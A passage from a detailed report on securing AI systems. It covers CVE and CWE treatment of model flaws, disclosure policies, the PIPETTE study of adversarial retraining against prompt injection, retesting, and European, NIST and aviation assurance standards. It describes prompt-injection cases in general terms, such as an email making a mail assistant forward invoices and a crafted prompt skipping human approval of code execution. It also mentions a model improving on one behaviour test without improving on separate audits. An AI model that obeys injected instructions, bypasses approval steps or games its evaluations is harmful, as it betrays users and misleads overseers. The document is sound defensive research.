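The repair is one length check. The tester resends the original email, tries subject lines of 256, 257 and 100,000 bytes, runs the fuzzer for another night and reruns the old tests. The maker releases a new version, the mail company installs it, and a scanner confirms the version number. This routine has to work for tens of thousands of flaws a year. There were 48,171 new CVE entries in 2025, and a forecast in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the 2026 total at about 70,000.

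### What an entry would identify in a model

Assigning a CVE number to the invoice flaw is harder. Spring and colleagues, who work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE entries. They considered using an entry to identify either a training method or a trained model.

Spring and colleagues used gradient descent, the small-step procedure that trains nearly every neural network, as their example of a flawed method. CERT/CC had already published a note saying that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. Under a literal reading of the CVE rules at the time, the method seemed to qualify for a single CVE number, because nobody knew a secure way to use it. But nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no maker to send a report to. Its CVSS score was 10.0, because scorers have to assume a reasonable worst case,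 which for a method used in cars is a crash. The flaw would get the same score in a program that sorts holiday photographs. Spring and colleagues suspected that CVSS was unsuitable for this kind of flaw.

Several analysts at CERT/CC thought that such a flaw belonged in CWE rather than CVE. One reason was that many organisations require their staff to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE number, and in this case there would have been no patch to install.

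A trained model is a more definite object. Spring and colleagues described a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular image-recognition models. An entry for those models could give specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to print on a shirt. However, people had copied and adapted both models many times, so tracking the copies would be a lot of work. Every released model would also have open entries, since attackers who knew a model's defences could fool it.

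At least one CVE entry appears to set a precedent for reporting flaws in learned components. CVE-2019-8760 describes a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The entry worked because it named a specific product and Apple could ship new weights to all of that product's users.

CWE has changed more, adding CWE-1427 to cover prompt injection. In 2020, its only entry for this kind of attack was CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. A security company's employee submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, and CWE's maintainers were still revising it in April 2026, according to the history reproduced by CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's incident response centre.

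Individual prompt-injection flaws do get CVE numbers, but the entries describe software, and neither of the two examples here names a flawed set of weights. One flaw, which CIRCL lists under CWE-1427, affects three version ranges of GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Another, in the GCVE database, affects a set of Amazon agent tools. A crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and so skip the step where a person approves running code. Users fix it by upgrading to version 0.8.5.

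This matches what the CVE Program has said so far. Its AI working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, and told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, goes further, arguing that a model's statistical behaviour, including its susceptibility to adversarial inputs, does not meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability and that application designers should deal with it.

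The claim about the definition is doubtful, because the rules let an implicit security policy count, and Spring and colleagues found that the earlier rules favoured giving gradient descent a CVE number. NVIDIA's practical argument is stronger, because a CVE entry is most useful when a customer can look up a version and install a better one. But if models are left out and the mail company's supplier learns that one version of its language model is unusually easy to hijack, other customers may have no public entry where they could find that out.

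As a compromise, Sinha and colleagues propose treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific case of it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. They point to Spectre, a class of processor flaws, where the industry patches known attacks when it can, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of defence. For the mail assistant, the class would be "indirect prompt injection", which would stay open. An instance would be "this model version, in this harness, forwards invoices when an email uses this technique". A tester can at least measure whether that instance has improved, but would have to judge when a reworded attack counts as a new instance.

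### Where to send the report

A tester who finds a flaw also needs someone willing to receive the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws. The share was 8% among companies that provide models and 68% among those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

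Piao and colleagues also report that prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policy mentions of it (71%), and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). So at most 10 of the 264 companies, or 4%, explicitly invited reports of prompt injection. Other companies may accept such reports without saying so, but someone who finds a flaw can't tell from the policy.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws from their bounties. Eight said the security impact was too small to demonstrate, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said nobody could reproduce the behaviour reliably, and two said they couldn't patch such flaws. Unreliable reproduction is a poor reason to reject the invoice flaw, because an attack that works in 12 runs out of 100 is reproducible if the report gives the number of runs. Exclusion from a bounty doesn't always mean that a company ignores the problem, since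 some companies, including Google, send certain AI reports to a separate channel.

Policies change quickly, and at least 20 companies updated theirs to cover AI in 2024. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

One attack may also work on several suppliers' models, and the finder then has to report it several times. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems let the finder stay anonymous. Many forms asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed its version, how the finder had accessed it and the finder's location.

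After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting flaws, with six required fields and others that depend on the kind of flaw. The form produces a machine-readable report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. This should save finders a lot of repeated work, but it can't make a supplier act on a report that the supplier's policy excludes.

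For the invoice flaw, a useful report would contain the full email, the user's request, the model version and settings, the tools that were switched on, and the result of 12 successes in 100 runs. Both the mail company and the model's supplier should receive the report, because the company can change the harness but only the supplier can retrain a rented model.

### More code flaws found, and fixed as fast

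Two studies from November 2026 looked at what happens when AI finds many more flaws to fix. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in code. The project began in April 2026 with 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May.

Mosk compared these 13 with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using the model, from October 2025 to September 2026. With $N_{it}$ as the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products that became public in month $t$, the main calculation was

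$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ accounts for each firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ accounts for changes that affected all firms that month, and $G_{it}$ is 1 once a firm has access. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 extra disclosures per firm each month. The increase included severe flaws and flaws that no automatic test can confirm.

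Fixes kept up, at least for the flaws Mosk could see. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the maker fixed it. Firms with access got no slower at fixing these flaws relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, still took a median of one day.

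The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison group. The "more than doubled" estimate comes from a comparison with Chinese firms, which are mostly much smaller and follow different disclosure laws. Against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40%, but that comparison had to stop in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access after that. Mosk found no clear difference in trend before access began, and a pretend launch one year earlier showed no effect, so the model probably caused a large increase.

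The finding about speed is less complete because it covers only flaws that makers had already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month. Thousands of reported flaws may still have been awaiting checks and repairs.

### More attacks found, and a weaker model

*PIPETTE* tested the equivalent process for a model, which is to find attacks that work and then retrain the model to resist them. The study used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn by trial and error to write injected instructions. Each program attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on a third of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith succeeded on over two thirds and collected 7,132.

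The team then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways, on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. Two of the three attacks adapted to the model's responses, with about 250 attempts per task. Under the attack that worked best against each copy, the one trained on 4,282 attacks failed on 11 of the 40 tasks and the one trained on 7,132 failed on 19.

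The table gives the same measure for two models and two ways of retraining. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for its own attempts. In imitation, it copies recorded actions from runs without an attack. The last column covers attacks from PIPETTE's own program.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
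| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a worse result in three of the four rows, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. The gap between 11 and 19 could also be chance, since a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two copies were equally vulnerable and the results were independent. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer model, but only weak evidence that it makes a model less safe.

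He et al. think that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few techniques. Once PISmith found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, it earned the same reward for reusing it with different names and account numbers. To check this, the team had a language model describe the technique in each attack, reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques, and measured how well the list explained a new set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's list stagnated or got worse as the collection grew. This supports the explanation, but nobody compared the language model's grades with human ones, and the team does not claim that missing techniques are the whole cause.

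The two studies count different things. Two CVE entries should describe flaws that a programmer can fix independently, so fixing both removes more than fixing one. Successful attack texts, however, may all exploit the same weakness in a model, so a thousand more may add little. Researchers who report finding and training on 7,132 attacks therefore need to state how many techniques those attacks represent. Mosk measured disclosures, repairs and known attacks, but did not directly test whether the repaired software was harder to break into.

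### Training on more varied attacks

PIPETTE changes what the attacking program gets rewarded for. A successful attack earns an extra

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{adv}}\,(1 - E),$$

where $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 if the attack worked and $E$ is how fully the techniques already on the list explain it. A reworded old trick has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The team rebuilds the list regularly, so the program can't keep collecting the reward for the same discovery. Its list reached about 0.6 on the new attacks for Qwen3-4B.

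These attacks gave the best result in every row of the table. They were also the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But the PISmith result makes it unlikely that quantity alone explains the difference.

The second half of PIPETTE deals with a side effect of retraining. Imitation made the models hard to hijack, but Llama-3.1-8B went from completing 40% of ordinary tasks to 16% after training on PISmith's attacks. A model that gives up on most tasks has fewer chances to do anything wrong. PIPETTE has the model check its planned actions against the user's request and also scores each token $y$ it writes:

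$$r_{\text{tok}}(y) = \log\frac{\Pr(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{\Pr(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}.$$

The trainers can use this score only because they know which text is the injection. Tokens score above zero if they fit the user's task and below zero if they fit the attacker's, so the model can learn which part of a run went wrong. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65%, slightly more than before retraining.

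The full method also worked on larger models. The stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 28 of 40 tasks against the original Qwen3.6-27B and on 2 after retraining. For GPT-OSS-20B, the number fell from 37 to 4. The 95% interval for 4 out of 40 is still wide, at about 3% to 24%, and the attacker was a small model with 4 billion weights. The team attacked the original model and retrained it only once, so the training attacks could not target weaknesses that retraining created.

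### Four differences from 2022

*Securing AI*, a 2022 brief by Lohn and Hoffman for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed four ways that machine learning flaws tend to differ from ordinary software flaws. Enough has happened since then to check whether these differences hold.

They expected patches to be harder. In their example, the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers lost 17 points of accuracy, needed extra training on over a billion images, and still failed more than half the time. They also described OpenAI leaving a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Developers now retrain and replace their models every few months, and PIPETTE cut successful attacks on a 27-billion-weight model from 28 tasks to 2 while lowering ordinary performance by only about one percentage point. Patches for models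 have become cheaper and better since 2022, but they still reduce the rate of failure without removing the flaw.

Lohn and Hoffman also expected many systems to be **inherently vulnerable**, because the maker knows about a flaw and can't or won't fix it. The policies that Piao and colleagues collected support this. In its policy, OpenAI mentions issues that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google says in its own that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that responsibility would shift from makers to users. That is only partly right for language models, since someone who rents an assistant can do little about its weights or code. Much of the work falls on the company between the maker and the user, which decides what the model can read and which tools it has.

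The third difference Lohn and Hoffman gave was that **flaws can be specific to each user**, because models adapt to a person's voice, face or habits. This is still true of a spam filter that learns from one user's labels. But most users of a rented language model share the same weights, and the attacks in Gray Swan's fixed set had worked across many models. Users now differ mostly in their mailbox, instructions and tools, so a tester still has to check each installation, but because of these differences rather than because the model has adapted to the user.

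Finally, they wrote that **published attacks are less useful to criminals**, because attacks on models were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory, so they recommended including more working attacks in disclosures. Later evidence has weakened this argument more than their others. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in most of its attempts against Opus 5, EchoLeak needed only an email, and the researchers who built a test set from Gray Swan's competition withheld most of its attacks.

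There is less evidence of criminal use. The malware campaign that Düzgün found on Hugging Face used an altered chat template, which is close to prompt injection but required control of the model's files. The GitLab and Amazon entries both list no known exploitation. This is weak evidence that criminals don't use such attacks, because only about 1% of CVE entries in Mosk's data show exploitation within three months of publication, and an email that fools a rented model may never get an entry. It is safer for testers to assume that criminals can use an attack that researchers have shown to work.

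### Retesting after retraining

Unlike a local repair to code, retraining can change any behaviour, as the small spam formula shows. After its earlier training step, "prize" had a weight of 1.25, "invoice" had a weight of −0.37 and $b$ was −0.97. A spam message with "prize" twice and "invoice" five times scored 0.42 and got through. If the makers add this message to the training data and take one more step of the same size, the weights move to about 1.37 for "prize" and −0.08 for "invoice", and $b$ moves to about −0.91.

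| Message | Correct answer | Score before | Score after | Result after, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported attack: "prize" twice, "invoice" five times | Spam | 0.42 | 0.80 | Caught |
| Invoice for tickets to a prize draw: each word once | Genuine | 0.48 | 0.59 | Wrongly moved to junk |
| New attack: "prize" twice, "meeting" four times | Spam | 0.38 | 0.46 | Still delivered |

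A tester who replayed only the reported attack would close the ticket, even though the retrained filter now misclassifies a genuine message and a spammer can get through again by changing one word. The third row assumes that "meeting" still has a weight of −0.5.

Retesting the invoice flaw in the language model therefore takes more than sending the same email again:

1. Run the original email on the new version at least 100 times with the same settings. No successes in 100 independent runs would put the upper bound on its success rate at about 3%.
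2. Run attacks that nobody used in training, including techniques that were missing from the training set.
3. Let an adaptive attacker work on the new version.
4. Rerun ordinary tasks and compare them one by one. If 35 tasks out of 1,000 newly succeed and 30 newly fail, the average has improved, but users have lost 30 things that worked.
5. Rerun tests of behaviour that the repair was not meant to affect, such as protecting passwords or handling mail in other languages.

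The comparison in step 4 needs several runs of each task, or random variation will look like damage.

The second step matters because a model can learn the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training directly on cases like those in one test of behaviour improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. A tester who saw only the first score would have thought the problem was largely solved. Testers should therefore keep some tests hidden from the people who retrain the model, and those tests should differ from the others in more than wording. For this reason, He and colleagues trained and tested on different benchmarks, though both include tools for email, calendars and files, so the test was not completely new.

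Each time developers see a test result and retrain in response, they learn something about the test, even if they never see the questions. A test set that has guided several rounds of repairs belongs with the regression tests, where it can still catch old failures that return. The tester then needs a new set to measure whether the retrained model is safer.

The mail company can't retrain its rented language model, but it can fix its own part of the invoice flaw. It changes the tool interface so that the assistant can email only addresses the user has approved, adds a unit test with the attacker's address, and releases a new version. If it sells the assistant to other companies, the repaired flaw can have a CVE entry listing the affected versions. The company keeps the model's weakness on its own list, along with the model version, the 12 successes in 100 runs, the control that now limits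 the damage, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. When the supplier releases a new model, the company repeats the five steps.

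## What evidence standards and assessors accept

The mail company now has test results, a repaired parser and a list of weaknesses that it can't repair. A customer or regulator may want an assessor to judge whether the assistant is secure enough to use. The assessor rarely has time to repeat the company's tests, so they mostly judge its evidence.

Assessors of conventional software look at two kinds of evidence. Process evidence concerns how people built the program, for example whether a second programmer reviewed every change. Product evidence concerns the finished program and consists mostly of tests traced to written requirements.

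### Aircraft software

DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for software on aircraft, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. Someone other than the developer has to check the work on 30 of them.

Suppose the mail parser had to meet this standard, and one requirement was "reject any message with a subject line over 256 bytes". The developers would have to show which lines of code implement that requirement, which tests check those lines, and the results of those tests. The assessor can also trace the code back to the requirements. Code that doesn't trace to any requirement could be a leftover, a mistake or a backdoor, so the developers must explain or remove it. At the strictest level, the tests must also reach full MC/DC coverage, which helps expose such code.

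Process evidence matters partly because testing can't show that failures are rare enough. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years on one machine.

The spam classifier's weights can't be traced to requirements. After the last retraining, for example, the word "prize" had a weight of about 1.37, and no requirement specifies that number. Each weight is in effect untraceable code that the developers can neither explain nor remove. Measuring code coverage doesn't help, because a single message can run every line.

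### NIST's development practices

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a general list of practices for building software. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), known as SP 800-218A, extends the framework to large AI models. It contains 48 tasks.

| Compared with the SSDF | Tasks | Example |
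| --- | --- | --- |
| Same task, no advice on AI | 9 | After finding a flaw, look for similar ones |
| Same task, with advice on AI | 30 | Control who can reach the code, which now includes the weights |
| Reworded task | 3 | Keep and share records of where each component came from |
| New task | 6 | Protect the training data |

Two of the other five new tasks are to "protect all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification" and to check data for "signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" before using it. The remaining three are to monitor the development environment for suspicious behaviour, record where the data came from, and include adversarial examples in training and testing. A company can do all of this and keep records to prove it.

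In their guidance on code review, Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all AI models for backdoors. A company can run a scanner and file the report, but no scanner can currently rule out a backdoor. Booth and colleagues accept that their practices can't fully cover model weights, and tell organisations to document whatever the practices leave out. An assessor should ask for that document first, because it is likely to contain the risks that matter most.

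SP 800-218A is mainly about process. It recommends testing models and retesting them after retraining, but it lets the company choose the tests and sets no result that the model must reach. It also describes itself as "not a checklist to follow". An assessor therefore learns very little from a company's claim to comply unless the company also lists the tasks it carried out and its reasons for omitting the others.

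NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through a series of overlays. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including language-model assistants and single agents. So far NIST has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an outline, in January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, so it applies to the spam classifier but not to the language model. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS in October 2026, after an executive order directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page still refers to SP 800-218A and mentions no revision of it.

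### European requirements

ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, published security requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It adopted them as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December (ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025)). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

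Only two of the standard's six provisions on testing are mandatory. Developers must test what they release, and operators must test before they deploy. The standard only recommends using independent testers. Elsewhere, ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the mail company couldn't just cite its supplier's system card. But it could meet all of these provisions by replaying twenty old attacks.

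One provision does concern a result, because it requires developers to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard gives no measure of this, and read literally, the provision would probably exclude every current language model. Other provisions more realistically allow for some extra risk remaining in AI systems, and require developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve. Operators must then tell users, so the mail company would have to warn its customers that a stranger's email might distort a summary.

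Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. An ordinary mail assistant probably isn't one, though a version that ranks job applications would be. The article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, including through poisoning and adversarial examples. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the supporting standards were late.

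Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model counts as a design change, which matters to companies that retrain every few months. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own system. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an outside body.

Companies can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, deals with quality management, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing these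 standards. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took effect.

The standard for the security part of Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its public comment period ended on 15 July 2026 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under an exceptional rule from October 2025, late AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the comments are favourable, and any corrections are left for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

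The draft looks more useful to a tester than the other documents because it has clauses on poisoning, adversarial testing, red teaming, what the attacker is assumed to know, and acceptance criteria. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with parts of several others, so it has little room for detailed thresholds. A company can also substitute its own measures if a recommended technique isn't reasonably attainable and the company justifies its choice. The draft doesn't cover conventional security, so a company that followed only this standard could overlook the mail parser.

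| Document | Process | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SP 800-218A | Yes | Recommended; the company chooses the type | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Required before release and deployment | Systems must "withstand" attacks, with no measure |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not mainly | No particular test | Resilience appropriate to the risks |
| EN 18286 | Yes | Only as part of managing quality | None for a particular model |
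| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes | Several types | Acceptance criteria, probably general |

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation can't simply exclude learned components. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions uses such as seeing in poor visibility, which conventional engineering handles badly. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

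The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute for tracing code "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they controlled the data and the training well enough for the model to meet its requirements. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the conditions in which the network must work, such as distances, angles, light and weather. EASA calls this the operational design domain.
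2. Collect images and show that they cover those conditions in suitable proportions and have correct labels.
3. Train the network, and record the data, the settings and the reasons for the main choices.
4. Test it on images that played no part in the training, including difficult ones.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that it still performs as required. The code that runs it has to meet the ordinary software standard.

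For a learned component, a requirement such as "find the runway in rain at dusk" traces to a set of images and a measured error rate instead of to lines of code.

SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards, are turning this approach into a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. Their committee has existed since 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

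That page also calls AI systems fundamentally non-deterministic, which is misleading for a runway detector with fixed weights and arithmetic. The difficulty is that nobody can trace the detector's answers to a requirement.

Learning assurance works best when engineers can describe the inputs in advance, such as the angles from which a pilot approaches a runway. It works less well for a component that reads email, because nobody can list every message a stranger might write. Test images that match normal flights are also weak evidence of security, since an attacker can look for the one image that makes the component fail.

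An assessor who traces aircraft code backwards can find a function that nobody asked for, but a runway detector with a backdoor could pass all five steps if no test image contained the trigger. EUROCAE's separate report on information security is also still a draft, and another report, on reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language-model assistants, so aviation's methods are some way from covering a component like the one in the mail assistant.

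### An assurance case for the mail assistant

When no standard sets a required result, the company can make its own argument for the assessor to challenge. It does this in an assurance case, a document that contains a claim, the argument for it and the supporting evidence.

The mail company's main claim could be that no stranger's email can make the assistant send mail to an address the user hasn't approved. The argument is that all mail leaves through the tool interface, which blocks unapproved addresses, and that the model can't change the approved list.

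A second, weaker claim is that a stranger's email seldom makes the assistant give the user a false summary, something code can't check. The test results in this example are invented.

| Part of the case | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code: mail leaves only through the tool interface | A list of all outgoing connections; tests showing that the system blocks the others, including requests for outside images | The list is missing a connection |
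| Code: the interface refuses unapproved addresses | Unit tests; ten nights of fuzzing with generated tool calls, with no forbidden mail | Two parsers read one address differently |
| Code: the model can't change the approved list | Code review; attempts to change the list through every tool | A new tool can edit contacts |
| Model: false summaries are rare | An adaptive attacker made 8,000 attempts in 40 scenarios; 16 succeeded, spread over 11 scenarios | A better attacker, or a new model version |
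| Both: the company runs what it tested | Hashes of the code and the spam classifier; logs of the rented model's name and settings | The supplier changes the model without changing its name |

The first three rows, together with the hashes of the code, support the main claim, which fails if any one of those rows is wrong. If the assessor is 95% sure of each row, the chance that all three are right could be as low as 85%, which may be less than the company needs even though each row looks strong.

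The fourth row leaves a risk that someone has to accept. The attacker in the test succeeded in 0.2% of attempts. At the 36,500 attacked requests a year used earlier, that would mean about 73 false summaries a year if real attackers did as well, and more if they did better. The case should give this number, because "the remaining risk is low" is too vague for a manager to accept. It should also name a manager with the authority to accept the risk and list the events that end the acceptance, such as a new model version or a successful attack on a customer.

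### Documented confidence

The main objection to assurance cases is that they can express more confidence than the evidence supports. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The person who writes the case also usually works for the company seeking approval.

This has happened with fatal results. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

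Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for dangers. Checklists have the same problem, since a company can file a record for every task in SP 800-218A without learning whether its model is easy to hijack. With an assurance case, the assessor can at least see which claims to challenge.

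An assurance case is only as good as the assessor's willingness to challenge it, and there is little direct evidence that systems with assurance cases fail less often than systems without them. For the mail assistant, the assessor could try to disprove one row of the table and ask to see the tests that failed as well as those that passed. The code rows are quick to check because the unit tests run in minutes. Checking the model row requires a new attacker whom the company didn't choose and who has enough time to adapt. If the assessor can't afford to hire one, the approval should cover only the main claim.
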